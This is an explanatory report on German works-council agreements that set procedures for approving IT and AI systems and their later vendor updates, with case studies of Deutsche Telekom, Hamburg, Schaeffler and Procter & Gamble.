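# Process-based agreements for AI systems that change after approval

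## What is a process-based agreement, and why use one instead of fixed rules?

A process-based agreement is a technology agreement that mainly sets out how the parties report, review and approve systems and later changes to them, while leaving the requirements for each system largely open. Regulators of medical devices, vehicles, cloud services and artificial intelligence (AI) use related procedures, but the best-documented agreements of this kind come from Germany, where employers negotiate over software with elected staff representatives.

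Suppose that in March the works council of an insurance company, the elected body that represents the employees, approves an office program for chat, calendars and video calls. In April the supplier adds a function that displays how long each person takes to answer messages, which the employer did not order and learned of late. If the agreement is a fixed list of permitted functions, the two sides must either switch the new one off or reopen the agreement, and they must do so again after the next update. Under a process-based agreement, the employer sends a change notice (a message that an approved system will change or has changed) and checks the function against criteria that both sides accepted beforehand. The two sides negotiate only if the function does not meet those criteria, and one that times individual replies very probably does not.

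A framework agreement is one standing agreement that covers many systems, with separate rules only for exceptions. The term describes an agreement's scope, while "process-based" describes the kind of rules it contains. A framework agreement could consist entirely of prohibitions, and a process-based agreement could cover a single system. In practice the two tend to go together, because a company that wants to stop writing a new agreement for every system needs a standing way to separate routine cases from difficult ones.

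*IT mitbestimmen in dynamischen Unternehmenswelten* (Bargmann 2023) gives the fullest account of such agreements. It covers four German employers: Deutsche Telekom, the industrial supplier Schaeffler, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, and the city-state of Hamburg. Bargmann is a professional adviser to works councils, the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung published the study, and the interviewees were works council members, their advisers and union officials. The study is therefore a good source on what the agreements contain, but a weaker one on what managers think of them.

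All four agreements combine procedure with fixed rules. As a general principle, they all rule out using software to monitor performance and behaviour, and most add more specific limits. Deutsche Telekom's agreement, for instance, combines a standard reporting form with a ban on evaluating data about groups of five people or fewer. At Schaeffler, managers who happen to find evidence of misconduct in a system's data may not use it to punish an employee unless it reveals a crime. Procter & Gamble allows telephone calls to be recorded only if the participants agree. Limits like these give reviewers a standard for judging a new system. Without them, the works council would keep receiving information but have no agreed grounds for objecting to any of it.

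Hamburg is a borderline case of a process-based agreement. The city and the unions agreed on a set of standard clauses. Negotiators assemble the text for each system from these clauses and settle the system's details in annexes. This saves them from arguing over the same wording each time, but every new system still needs its own agreement.

### The works council's right to consent

Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001) is the legal basis for agreements in private companies. It provides for a works council in every establishment that normally has at least five permanent employees with voting rights, three of whom must be eligible for office. Employees elect the council by secret ballot every four years. It has one member in the smallest establishments and 35 in those with 7,001 to 9,000 employees. Companies with several sites can also have a central works council, and corporate groups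 can have a group-level one. The employer and the works council put what they negotiate into works agreements (*Betriebsvereinbarungen*), which are written contracts that apply to the staff of the establishment or company.

On many subjects the employer only has to inform the works council or hear its opinion. On others the council has a right of co-determination. According to the Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, a guide for companies setting up in Berlin, this means the employer can act only if the council agrees, and an arbitration board decides if the two cannot agree. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Act, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing or operating technical equipment "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees" (translation by the law firm Luther).

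Under the settled case law of the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), Germany's highest court for employment disputes, a device need only be suitable for monitoring, even though this departs from the wording of the statute, as the law firm Noerr explains in *Can the works council act as an employer?*. Taken literally, that wording would cover a camera over a workbench but not a spreadsheet.

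The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Grundsatzbeschwerde* (2018) shows that section 87 can cover even Microsoft Excel. An employer had begun to record attendance times in a spreadsheet instead of by hand, and the works council obtained an order against doing so without its consent. The employer wanted the highest court to rule that section 87 covers everyday standard software only above some minimum threshold of seriousness. The judges refused to hear the appeal because they considered the answer obvious. A data-processing system counts as monitoring equipment if it collects and records data on behaviour or performance that can be traced to an individual, whether or not the employer means to evaluate the data. The court had already applied this test in 2012 to personnel administration with the business software SAP ERP, and saw no reason to treat Excel differently.

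The test exists because the consent right protects employees' personality rights, meaning their legal claim to be more than objects of observation. The judges saw no room for a threshold because technology that stores, links and displays information about people at work endangers those rights, however common the product is. There is also a practical argument for the test, though the court did not rely on it in this case. The works council can establish what a program records, but it has no good way to verify an employer's intentions, which can change after the approval.

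Later decisions followed this line. In *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2024), the Bundesarbeitsgericht required consent for a headset system that let supervisors listen to conversations among employees, even though the system recorded nothing. But the right has limits. In *Mitbestimmung bei automatisiertem Namensabgleich* (2017), the court held that an employer did not need consent to compare staff names by computer with the European Union's lists of terrorism suspects, because a match or the lack of one reveals nothing about how a person behaves in connection with work.

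Few office programs fall outside that limit, since most log who opened, wrote or changed something and when. According to Freshfields' *Workplace transformation* (2026), a briefing for employers, the labour courts read the provision so broadly that it also covers virtually any use of AI, and the procedure takes from a few weeks to several months. If an employer skips the procedure, the works council can ask a court to stop the introduction of a tool or suspend one already running, as the law firm Covington explains in *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026).

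Which works council has to agree depends on how the employer sets up the software. ADVANT Beiten's *Competence of the General Works Council in the case of uniform use* (2022) describes a company that planned to run Microsoft's Office 365 at all its sites as a single, centrally administered installation. A local works council claimed the right to negotiate. In *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2022), the Bundesarbeitsgericht gave that right to the central works council, because an installation that allows central monitoring of everyone requires one rule for all sites. Cloud software thus tends to move negotiations to bodies that handle the systems of a whole company.

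Employers' advisers object to the breadth of the right. Luther complains that some works councils are obstructive and exercise the right for its own sake. The industry association Bitkom (2023) asked the Bundestag to limit it to cases in which an employer actually uses data for monitoring, or at least to exempt data processed for IT security. A narrower right would reduce the number of approvals, and with it the need for special procedures. But even exempting security data would put some of the company's most revealing records beyond the works council's reach. Bargmann points out that security software, which the company needs, processes data on all employees in the background, and that the same data are excellently suited to comprehensive surveillance. No technical barrier restricts them to security purposes.

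The law may change. As of July 2026, Covington expected employers' associations and unions to draft proposals for the governing coalition, which wants to make it easier and faster for companies to introduce AI while respecting co-determination.

Parliament has so far strengthened works councils' access to advice instead. Section 80(3) of the Act lets a works council call in an outside expert where it needs one. Employers can dispute that need, but since a 2021 amendment the law takes it for granted when the works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer has to pay for the expert, as Covington notes, though the two sides must still agree on the person and the fee. The amendment did not change the scope of the consent right, but it does let a works council get an expert to explain the AI system it is asked to consent to.

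### Lists, screenshots and binders

A right to consent leaves open what the agreement should contain. In the 1990s and 2000s, the parties usually described the system as completely as they could. According to Bargmann, these agreements included a broad technical description, an inventory of data fields and drop-down lists, screenshots of the input screens, and a list of permitted reports, meaning the evaluations that the software can produce from its data. Any report not on the list was forbidden. The agreements also contained general references to data protection law and a general ban on monitoring. For SAP software, an agreement and its annexes could fill several binders.

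For example, a works agreement quoted by the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2021) has an annex listing employee data that needs special protection. The employer must in principle obtain the works council's consent before it first uses any special program to query or evaluate that data.

Anyone can check compliance under this method, because a report is either on the list or not, and a works council that finds an unlisted one does not have to argue about criteria. But the lists are only useful if the system is small enough to describe and does not change too often. SAP's software came with several thousand standard reports, to which customers added their own, and Bargmann calls the attempt to list them hopeless. Screenshots and report lists took a great deal of work to produce and went out of date whenever the software changed. The agreements also mostly recorded what the employer planned to do anyway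 and seldom changed how it handled a system. This last failing is the most serious, because it would have remained even if the software had never changed.

Procter & Gamble had a related problem. Its German works councils had signed separate agreements on individual tools, including a chat program and a display that shows whether a colleague is available. The agreements repeated one another, especially in the ban on monitoring, and several programs did more or less the same thing for each function. In 2017, at the employer's suggestion, the two sides signed a single agreement on functions such as telephony, chat and screen sharing, whichever program provides them, so the text no longer automatically has to be revised when the software is updated.

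An agreement on one system also protects data only while they stay in that system, a problem that better lists could not have solved. Bargmann gives the example of a company with one agreement on its SAP software and another on its sales database. Analysis tools such as Microsoft's Power BI can combine data from both into findings about employees that neither system could have produced alone, and neither agreement covers those findings. In 2023, Bargmann knew of no mature model for regulating such combinations. Rules on functions, like those at Procter & Gamble, do not solve the problem either, because people have to know about a function before they can write a rule for it.

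### When the supplier decides the timing

Works councils at least had time to negotiate the older agreements. A company bought a version of a program, installed it on its own computers and kept it for years. Moving to the next version was a separate project with a budget and a date, and the works council could negotiate while the IT department prepared.

Continuous vendor updating, which the industry calls evergreen IT, has removed that interval. The supplier changes the software in small steps, and the customer cannot choose when. Customers also now subscribe to software instead of buying it. They no longer have to carry out large migrations or deal with the trouble of running Office 2013, 2016 and 2019 side by side. In exchange, as Bargmann described the practice in 2023, they had to cope with a version change about twice a year for each application.

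Suppliers publish a roadmap of planned changes some time ahead, but the contents of a release are certain only a few weeks before it goes live. Freshfields estimates that the consent procedure takes a few weeks to several months, so a works council that examines every release as if it were a new system will often finish after employees have started using the release. Bargmann reports that even accelerated procedures usually cannot meet the suppliers' dates.

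Suppliers send the details of a release only to the system's administrators. The personnel department, which traditionally informed the works council, does not receive them, so the council depends on technical staff to pass them on and to recognise which of many small changes affect employees.

A problem of power underlies the problem of timing. The works council's rights to information, inspection and consent bind the employer, but the employer does not write the software. Bargmann observes that even large customers can hardly get the suppliers of standard products to make specific changes. The parties can therefore negotiate mostly over how the product is used: the purposes for which managers may use it, who has access to which data, which functions stay off where the supplier allows that, and, as a last resort, whether the company keeps using it at all. An agreement that prescribes a program's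 features commits the employer to something it does not control. An agreement can instead require the employer to pass on news of changes, check them against agreed limits and stop using whatever fails the check. The employer can fulfil these duties, provided that the supplier tells it enough about the changes.

### Terms for AI

AI products reach most employers through the same subscriptions, and a few terms help to keep apart the things that can change in them.

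An AI model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is the model plus everything that makes it usable: its instructions, data sources, tools and user interface. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on new data, such as a company's past correspondence with customers.

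Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it in its own work. An insurance company that subscribes to a chat assistant for its claims department is a deployer. If it builds an assistant for its own staff, it is both provider and deployer, so its works council negotiates directly with the developer. If it subscribes to one, the works council doesn't negotiate with the developer, and the provider can replace the assistant's underlying model without changing the name or screens.

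## How does such an agreement handle a new system and its later changes?

Deutsche Telekom has two agreements with its group works council that together cover a program from its first specification to, if necessary, its shutdown. One covers the planning, introduction, use and change of IT systems in general. The parties adopted it after a trial from November 2018 to March 2021. The other, signed in July 2021, covers digital collaboration (chat, video meetings, shared documents and calendars) and contains the rules for updates that a supplier installs at short notice.

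The company had more than 91,000 employees in Germany in 2022. Their group works council has 27 members and leaves most of the detailed work to an IT committee. The committee consists of four of the 27 and some technically minded members of local works councils. Two staff units support them.

### Three minutes per item

Before the reform, the employer reported each planned system to the group works council in a long catalogue with many annexes, including statements on security and data protection and expert reports on ergonomics and accessibility. As Bargmann describes in *Gute IT digital mitbestimmen* (2022), the committee then had six weeks to read the material, ask questions and get answers. A single session sometimes covered over 100 items. For years the two sides tracked the items by emailing each other huge spreadsheets.

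A committee cannot work like this because it has too little time for each item. By 2022 it regularly handled up to 150 items per session. Assuming a session lasts eight hours without a break, that leaves 480 / 150 = 3.2 minutes for each. Even a member who spent six 40-hour weeks preparing full-time would have only 96 minutes per item to read a catalogue with its expert reports and chase missing answers. Members can divide the reading among themselves, but they all have to take part in a joint discussion. If they want half an hour for each difficult system, they can discuss 16 in a day and have to settle the other 134 items, about nine in ten, in some other way.

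The figure of 150 dates from after the reform, so the committee still faced many systems under the new procedure. The procedure was meant to reduce how many of them need discussion.

The old procedure also involved the works council too late. The employer had to prepare so much material first that the council often heard of a project only when it could no longer propose many changes or alternatives. This caused particular trouble with the software that Telekom develops itself in short cycles. Its developers came to see the council as the body that stopped them just before they finished. Giovanni Suriano, who chairs the IT committee, told Bargmann that the council did not want to be pushed into that role and so had its own reasons to rethink the process.

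### From specification to use

The new procedure starts once a department has specified its requirements for a planned system. The department fills in a system profile (*Steckbrief*), the employer's standard form for describing a system, its purposes and any departure from the agreed rules. The form has checkboxes for the criteria that the parties call "good IT". If the system will not meet any of them, the department must state the departure and explain why it is necessary.

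The employer then checks whether anything in the profile calls for action under the framework agreement. Reasons for action include the processing of personal data, poor ergonomics or accessibility, possible job cuts and a need for training. If neither the employer nor the group works council sees a need to act, the profile becomes an annex to the framework agreement and the company can start using the system. It does not have to wait for a vote, because the council already consented when it signed the framework agreement. If action is needed, both sides name negotiators, who work out the missing rules and record them in the profile. The procedure is the same for software Telekom buys and software it writes.

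The council's right to consent still applies to every system. The council consents once, in advance, to all systems that keep to the rules, and decides separately on those that do not. The advance consent is therefore reliable only if the profile is complete. If a system does something that its profile leaves out and the rules forbid, the council has not agreed to it.

Bargmann's account is unclear about how closely the council examines a profile without departures. In one passage both sides establish that there is no need to act, while in another the employer's assurance seems to be enough. The *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, a model agreement on AI with commentary from Ruhr University Bochum, describes a more active council, which helps to develop the profiles after the employer has informed it of a plan. If the examination finds no need for action, the parties close the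 profile and the IT agreement applies as it stands. Otherwise they renegotiate parts of the agreement. Probably someone on the council's side sees every profile, but the full council decides only on the difficult ones.

Both sides handle the cases in JIRA@BR, a shared project management program they introduced in March 2021 after a three-month test. According to the committee's deputy chair, Mathias Schmidt, it prevents the employer from passing on incomplete information and reminds both sides of deadlines. Schmidt can also see which functions the departments are planning. This addresses the old problem of lateness, because the council can object while a plan is still easy to change.

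### What counts as good IT

A department that ticks the boxes makes fairly precise promises about monitoring. Reports may only cover groups of more than five employees, and the department must anonymize personal data before evaluating it. Nobody may enter appraisals in free-text fields. Log files may be used only for data protection and IT security. Employees may see only the data they need for their own work, and the system has to enforce this technically. Bargmann's example is a Japanese purchasing manager, who will rarely need a German machine operator's progress reports. In ticket systems, which assign tasks and track their completion, the agreement prohibits searching and filtering by features that identify a person.

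The promises on other subjects are vaguer. On data protection, the employer must ensure compliance with the law "through suitable measures", which the agreement does not specify. On ergonomics and accessibility, the agreement refers to laws and technical standards, and the representatives of severely disabled employees join the procedure at the same time as the works council. If an accredited firm finds defects, the employer must draw up a plan to remedy them and document it in the profile. The defects do not delay the launch, however, so a system may go live even if some employees can barely use it.

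Some systems cannot meet the criteria. Software for managing talent and performance, for example, has to process information about employees' performance to be of any use, so it needs its own agreement. The parties also negotiate separately on fundamentally new subjects with wide effects, and on special needs that the framework agreement does not cover.

*KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement* (Bargmann, 2025) describes such an exception at Telekom, which wanted to introduce Eightfold, a personnel system that uses AI to match people with vacancies and projects. From summer 2023, the two sides spent 20 days negotiating the agreements for it. At eight hours a day, that is enough time for 3,000 items at 3.2 minutes each. A works council has time for such negotiations only if most other systems pass without any.

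### Sorting the changes

The framework agreement also applies when a system already in use changes. To save effort, the parties divide cases into critical ones, which need the council's attention, and uncritical ones. The group works council explains its criteria in a training document for its own members. The uncritical cases include:

- interfaces that carry no personal data about employees
- the deletion of roles, which are sets of access rights
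- reports that do not relate to individuals
- version changes that leave functions and data processing as they were
- changes that have no effect on employees

The criterion on versions matters most for later changes. It determines which changes send a system back for review. A release that repairs errors or speeds up the program can go ahead, while one that adds a function or starts to process other data needs a closer look. An administrator can usually use the supplier's documentation to tell which kind a release is. It is harder to judge from a technical description whether a change affects employees, because that depends on how managers and teams use the program.

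The criterion is ambiguous. In Bargmann's summary, a version change is uncritical if it alters no "functionality and/or data processing". Suppose a supplier leaves the functions unchanged but begins to send usage data to a new analysis service. This release is uncritical if unchanged functions are enough, but the council must look at it if the data processing has to stay the same as well. The stricter reading fits the purpose of the consent right much better, since employees may not notice a change in data processing.

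Someone has to classify each case as "critical" or "uncritical" before the review begins, when nobody has examined it thoroughly. Bargmann remarks that this makes the label itself critical. Wrongly marking a harmless change as critical wastes half an hour of the committee's time, but if someone wrongly marks a harmful change as uncritical, nobody may look at it again until an employee complains. With 134 uncritical items per session, a hypothetical error rate of one in fifty would let two or three harmful changes through each time. A procedure that discusses only one case in ten therefore depends heavily on how accurately someone sorts the cases beforehand.

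### When the update arrives before the review

The agreement on digital collaboration builds on the framework agreement and covers functions, whichever product provides them. These include communication, shared editing, calendars, software development and project management. Colleagues can see much of what others do in such programs, but nobody may use this to monitor performance or behaviour. Only members of a group may access its personal data, and only for their work. Groups may keep statistics to improve their own way of working, but managers may not use these in their role as disciplinary superiors. The employer may not base disciplinary measures on data from collaboration tools or combine that data with other records, such as working hours.

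Telekom can test a system before introducing it generally, for at most three months and with at most 100 employees. These limits stop a test from turning into a general introduction without approval, which could easily happen with a popular program. All the usual rules apply to a centrally planned test, including the council's involvement, except that the employer only has to submit the evidence on ergonomics and accessibility later, if it decides to go ahead.

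The agreement has a separate section on continuous vendor updates. If a release arrives too quickly for Telekom to meet its own deadlines for involving the council, the company may provisionally keep using the system, but only under the rules of the framework agreement. If the release departs from those rules, for instance by adding a new function, the employer and the council must negotiate without delay. If they cannot agree, an escalation procedure begins, which can lead to a temporary block on use, a technical solution or, as a last resort, shutting the system down.

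Provisional use is a compromise for releases that the supplier delivers too late for the council to review beforehand. The program keeps running under the old limits, and only the new functions remain in dispute. Stopping the program until the council had finished each review might leave tens of thousands of employees without video meetings over a minor change, such as a new emoji menu, but if every release could run unconditionally, the council's consent would come too late to matter. The clause works best when administrators can switch off the new function separately.

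The two sides also set up a working group, with three members from each, to prepare rules for the collaboration tools. Bargmann expects that the group could become important for keeping the rules up to date, because these tools change often and many of them do the same job.

### An example: automatic meeting summaries

Suppose Telekom has used a video meeting program for two years and the program's profile shows no departures. The supplier then announces that in three weeks the program will start writing a summary after every meeting, with the participants' names, what they said and which tasks they accepted. The agreements contain most of the rules needed to deal with this case.

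The program's administrators receive the announcement and send the council a change notice. The case is clearly critical because the release adds a function, and the program now processes speech and attributes statements to people. The department therefore has to describe the summaries in the profile, state their purpose and declare whether they comply with the rules.

The collaboration agreement allows recordings only at information events, assemblies and similar occasions. If a program records a meeting in order to summarise it, it may therefore not do so at everyday meetings, such as a weekly team meeting. For a permitted event, the organiser still has to apply to a designated office. That office informs the group works council in good time, and the council can have the plan explained and can object if it gives reasons.

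But the program may process the sound as people speak and store only the text. The parties would then have to decide whether a summary counts as a recording. The employer could argue that teams have always taken minutes and that the agreement does not forbid them. The council could reply that a colleague taking minutes leaves out careless remarks and jokes about the boss, whereas the program may keep them. It could add that a manager would learn far more about a person from minutes of every meeting, searchable by name, than from occasional handwritten ones. The council seems to have the better argument if the text names the speakers, but the employer's comparison is quite convincing if the text lists only decisions and tasks.

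Whatever the answer, only the members of the group could open a summary, and a manager could not cite it in a warning letter. Nobody could compare the list of participants with the record of working hours. The agreement also requires collaboration systems to let individuals delete data. It is not obvious how this would work for a text about ten people if one of them wants to remove a sentence that another needs, so the negotiators would have to find a rule.

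Three weeks will hardly be enough for all this. Under the clause on supplier updates, employees can keep holding video meetings while the parties negotiate. As Bargmann summarises it, the clause does not expressly settle whether the new summary function may run in the meantime. But since the standing rules remain in force, it is safest for the administrators to switch it off. The parties could then agree to test it with up to 100 employees to find out, for example, whether it attributes statements to the right people and whether participants speak less freely.

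After the test they might permit summaries without speakers' names, provided that everyone in the meeting agrees. They would record this in the profile, and the changed program would go through re-approval, a new decision on a previously approved system. If they cannot agree, the first escalation step would be to block the function temporarily. A technical solution might be a setting that deletes the names before the program saves the text.

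If the supplier allows neither, Telekom would in theory have to shut down the program. Deutsche Telekom's *Working in the digital age* reports that the group's staff spent about 1.58 billion minutes in conference calls in 2025. The employer knows that no works council would lightly stop those calls, but it would not want to test whether the council would do so. The threat of a shutdown is therefore more useful as a reason to find a technical solution than as a step anyone expects to take.

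Later updates to the summaries would be sorted in the same way. A correction to the page layout is uncritical. A new chart of how long each participant spoke is critical, and would violate the ban on monitoring unless the supplier made it possible to turn the chart off. The case is harder if the supplier replaces only the AI model that writes the summaries. The function is still called a summary and uses the same data, so the change looks uncritical under the council's criteria, which cover new functions and new uses of data but not changes in output quality. Yet the new model might attribute statements to the wrong people more often, or describe a hesitant answer as a refusal.

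### Trust and the right to undo

The procedure saves time because the works council relies on what the employer declares. Bargmann calls mutual trust the basis of the model. During the negotiations, some council members doubted that they could trust the employer, and others feared that the council would lose influence. The doubters accepted the model only because it came with a veto and an escalation procedure.

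The council can use the veto if a system in operation turns out to need further rules even though its documentation indicated that it would not. If the employer breaks the framework agreement, for example by processing employee data without permission, it has to block the data by technical means until the parties have completed an examination. It may not use the data for disciplinary or other employment measures against anyone. If the escalation procedure does not produce an agreement, the employer has to remove the functions concerned. Such a rollback, which can also mean returning a system to an earlier approved state, can affect systems that have been running for some time.

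The council thus gave up much of its power to delay a system's launch and gained a stronger right to have the system corrected afterwards. This was probably a good exchange for most systems, because a committee with about three minutes per item could delay a launch but could seldom find out whether the delay was justified. The employer also has more reason to fill in the profile honestly if a false declaration may later mean losing a function it has paid for and trained people to use.

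The exchange is less favourable where harm is hard to notice or reverse. The council can veto only what it has discovered, and a manager will still remember what a forbidden report revealed about an employee after the function is removed. Removal also becomes harder the longer people have relied on the function, which puts pressure on the council to tolerate it.

Employers can also make false declarations in good faith. Bargmann notes that common business software packages hardly comply with the German standards for ergonomics, and that some leading suppliers pay little attention to the legal duty to build data protection into a product's design. A department that buys such a package may tick the boxes for both without knowing that the declaration is false. The council has much more influence over software that Telekom writes itself, because it can ask for changes during development.

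Telekom was a good place to try such a model. Both sides wanted faster procedures, and Bargmann reports that they argued mostly over wording. They also had more than two years of pilot operation before committing themselves. The Bochum model agreement traces the company's cooperative habits partly to its origin in the state-owned Deutsche Bundespost, and points out that the approach takes time, staff and expertise that many smaller firms lack.

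Even at Telekom the change was hard on the works council. Many members lacked the technical knowledge to judge the systems and were glad to leave them to the IT committee, whose judgment they then had to trust. Schmidt called the reform "a bet on the future" and admitted that the council had badly underestimated how much training its own members would need for the procedure and for JIRA@BR. After a year, Bargmann described the first experiences as very positive, with clearer rules and a high level of mutual trust. Bargmann bases this assessment on two council members and a union official who supported the reform, and gives no figures on processing times or on how often the council used its veto.

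The council and the employer still disagree about how far the council can check the employer's declarations for itself. Bargmann reported in 2025 that the council asks for its own access to the system in every new project, with a user role that lets it see what the software does. The employer objects that works councils rarely use such access when they have it. Bargmann partly agrees, because many council members still lack the necessary skills, and sees teaching them as a permanent task for the group works council.

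## How well have these agreements coped with changing IT systems?

Process-based agreements have reduced the work per new or changed system, but works councils still spend more time on IT than before because the number of cases keeps rising. Bargmann concludes this about all four employers in the 2023 study (Telekom, Hamburg, Schaeffler and Procter & Gamble). There is much less evidence on whether the agreements protect employees better than fixed rules would.

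Telekom agreed in advance on criteria for "good IT", Hamburg on wording, Schaeffler on general principles, and Procter & Gamble on rules for functions. These choices largely determine which changes an agreement can cover without new negotiations.

### Hamburg's standard clauses

Hamburg employs about 70,000 people in its ministries, district offices, police, schools and universities. They elect many separate staff councils, the public-sector counterpart of works councils, but no joint one for the whole city. Under Hamburg's staff representation law, the unions' umbrella organisations negotiate whenever several authorities will use the same program, which is the case for most software.

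Before the reform, both sides sent different negotiators for different subjects, so they could not always build on earlier compromises. The city also regularly took weak clauses from agreements on fairly harmless systems and proposed them as the model for systems that affected employees much more. The standard clauses, in force since January 2019, solved this problem. The two sides took several years to agree on them, although hardly anyone disputed their content. According to Rainer Callsen, an adviser to the staff councils of the district offices, the city would rather have negotiated afresh each time than commit itself.

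The clauses avoid arguments over wording, but every new system still needs its own agreement. At the time of Bargmann's interviews, 30 systems were waiting for negotiations. Domenico Perroni, a union secretary, said the unions could hardly cope.

The standard text includes a procedure for changes, but its drafters assumed that the city would run software on its own servers and replace it at long intervals. In 2023 Hamburg had not yet moved to the cloud versions of SAP and Microsoft 365, and Bargmann expected it to need additional clauses by the time it did. Hamburg's experience therefore provides little evidence about continuous vendor updates. It does show that a procedure can go out of date as a list of screenshots can, though more slowly.

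Hamburg has done better at checking systems after their introduction. Once employees have used a program for an agreed period, the city surveys them anonymously about how well it fits their work, how easy it is to use and whether their training was adequate. It then discusses the results with the unions. These surveys have led to improvements, including to a troublesome system at the social welfare office.

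The evaluations also showed that some software was not really accessible to people with disabilities, even where the city had made accessibility a condition of the tender. In response, the city's IT service provider set up a centre for accessibility and ergonomics, and the city now routinely has outside experts test software it plans to buy. This is one of the clearest improvements in the study, and it came from examining programs in use. However, the agreement does not specify what must happen when a survey reveals a problem, so the outcome depends on the people involved.

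Surveys are useful when systems change because employees judge the program as it is when they answer, including any updates that nobody reported to the unions. But a single survey covers only the changes the supplier has made by then, so the city would have to repeat it to cover later updates to a cloud service.

### Schaeffler's register of approved versions

Schaeffler, which makes parts for cars and industrial machinery, has over 30,000 employees at more than 20 sites in Germany. Under its 2018 framework agreement, an IT committee of eleven works council members examines each new system and clears it with or without conditions. The parties write separate agreements only for complex systems, such as Office 365 and the personnel software SuccessFactors. Even in those agreements, the council leaves out technical details, partly to save time and partly because it sees no reason to do the employer's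 work.

The council tracks its approvals in the register of personal data processing that European data protection law requires every employer to keep. The register lists the purposes of the processing, the people affected, the recipients and the deletion periods. According to Bargmann, most companies keep it as a formality and it reveals little. Schaeffler's is very detailed and also records the current version of each program.

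Suppose the council approved version 4 of a maintenance program and the register now lists version 5. The council can see that its approval may no longer match what employees are using, and can ask what has changed, which the register does not show. The register is only useful if someone keeps it up to date, but the employer has its own reason to do so, since the data protection authorities can impose heavy fines for an incomplete register. The method is probably less reliable for cloud services, where a supplier can switch on a function without giving the customer a new version number.

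Jürgen Frank, the committee's spokesperson, says that the council relies on the employer to keep the rules and would threaten to have a system shut down if the employer broke them. Violations have been rare and mostly unintentional, and the two sides have resolved them by talking. Frank also admits that the employer cannot guarantee the general ban on monitoring, because the company's products and machines constantly collect data. For him, the important thing is that the employer does not act on what it learns about individuals. A rule against acting on this information copes well with updates because it still applies when a new version collects more data.

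The council has also had a change made to a system itself. The managers of an intranet project wanted everyone to see each user's preferred contacts and most recently opened files. This would have let colleagues and superiors find out who was in touch with the works council. The council had the function switched off, although the project managers objected.

### Rules for functions at Procter & Gamble

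Procter & Gamble has about 8,500 employees at nine German sites and handles some 270 IT projects a year. Its framework agreement began with a dispute over internet access. The company wanted to give all employees access under a company policy, which it believed did not need the works council's consent. The council insisted on an agreement and obtained one through an arbitration board after long negotiations.

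The IT department's internal procedure, I-Risk, produces a data sheet on each new or changed system and the personal data it processes. It also suggests which works council is responsible and puts the case on the agenda of a 13-member data committee. The company releases the system only after the committee approves it.

Most changes go ahead under the existing agreement, and both sides try to alter its text as little as possible. This works because the rules concern what people do with the software. Wolfgang Hübinger, a member of the works council, told Bargmann that the council asks what the company wants to do with a program, not what the program can do, and writes down what is allowed. If the company replaces one telephone program with another, for example, the participants still have to agree before anyone records a call.

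Rules on functions can still become outdated when people change how they work. Under the agreement, employees can choose whether to use their cameras in video meetings and whether to show colleagues if they are available. The parties wrote these rules before the pandemic, when video meetings were much less common. Bargmann points out that a team working mainly by video may now find it hard to plan its tasks if some members decline to take part fully. Hübinger reports no such problems. But agreements from the 1990s often made even email voluntary, and an employee whose company never updated its agreement could in theory still cite it as a reason not to read email.

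A more serious gap concerns programs that employees build themselves. Microsoft's office package includes Power Apps and Power Automate, which let people create small applications without programming skills. Most of these are harmless, but suppose a team leader builds one that sends out reminders and also logs when each colleague finishes a task. Nobody sends the works council a change notice, because the supplier has not released an update and the IT department has not started a project. The team leader has probably never read the agreement and may see the log as a convenience. Bargmann thinks such tools are a problem for co-determination and require new methods.

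### Less work per case, more in total

Of the four employers, only Schaeffler provides figures on committee time before and after its agreement. Before the agreement, the IT committee met four times a year for a day and a half, or six days in total. By the time of Bargmann's study, it met about ten times a year for up to two and a half days, or up to 25 days in total. This was up to about four times as much meeting time, not counting regular talks with the employer, the IT security department and the data protection officer.

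The committee deals with six to ten systems per meeting, or 60 to 100 a year. With eight-hour days, it has up to 200 hours a year for them, or between two hours and three hours and 20 minutes per system. That is roughly 40 to 60 times as long as the 3.2 minutes available for each item at Telekom. The two companies probably count cases differently, and Telekom's items may include many small changes. Still, the difference shows that a framework agreement does not by itself determine how thoroughly a council examines systems.

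Bargmann does not report how many systems Schaeffler's committee examined before 2018, so the figures show that total effort rose but not that effort per case fell. The study relies on the interviewees' judgement for the fall in effort per case.

The total workload can rise even when an agreement works. If an agreement halves the work per case while the number of cases triples, the council has one and a half times as much work as before, instead of three times as much. The councils also chose to spend some of the time they saved following projects more closely. The reason makes little difference to their members, though. Bargmann describes IT as a full-time job even for committee members who are also supposed to do their ordinary work.

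The study has other limits besides its union-linked publisher. Bargmann selected employers whose councils had found a way to deal with the large number of systems, and describes no agreement that failed or lapsed. The study also does not compare these employers with a similar one that kept writing a separate agreement for each system. The accounts of Schaeffler and Procter & Gamble each quote only one works council member.

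The reports of rare violations are particularly hard to interpret. A works council may find few violations because the employer keeps the rules, or because the council has no good way of noticing when the employer breaks them. The study contains no figures that could distinguish between these explanations, such as the results of technical audits or the number of employees disciplined because of data from IT systems. The study makes a good case that the procedures are workable, but it cannot show how much they protect employees.

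### Evidence from other companies

Bargmann's *Digitalisierungsvereinbarung und gute Arbeit* (2023) describes an unnamed provider of technical services with about 10,000 employees in Germany, which has had a framework agreement on IT since 2000. When the parties revised it in 2019, they added rules on data protection but left those on monitoring essentially unchanged, because these had worked well for almost 20 years. In some parts of the company, the works councils now take part in IT projects instead of concluding agreements on individual systems. One works council member said they used to get lost in technical descriptions.

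This company had trouble with cloud software, however. Management sometimes "forgot", as Bargmann puts it, to inform the works council about it. After some disputes, the company set up a central platform with a mandatory field, so that anyone describing a new IT project must name the works council responsible. This only helps if someone registers a project, and people may not recognize an update to a cloud service already in use as a new project.

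Contact centres are a harder case because software can time every call and break, and employers have a strong motive to monitor people. In *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalized services*, university researchers Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady (2023) compared the contact centres of two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. In both, employee representatives used their rights and institutions to protect workers' privacy and discretion over their work from remote monitoring and workforce management software. They drew on different sources of power, including co-determination rights, the enforcement of data protection law and established forms of cooperation with management.

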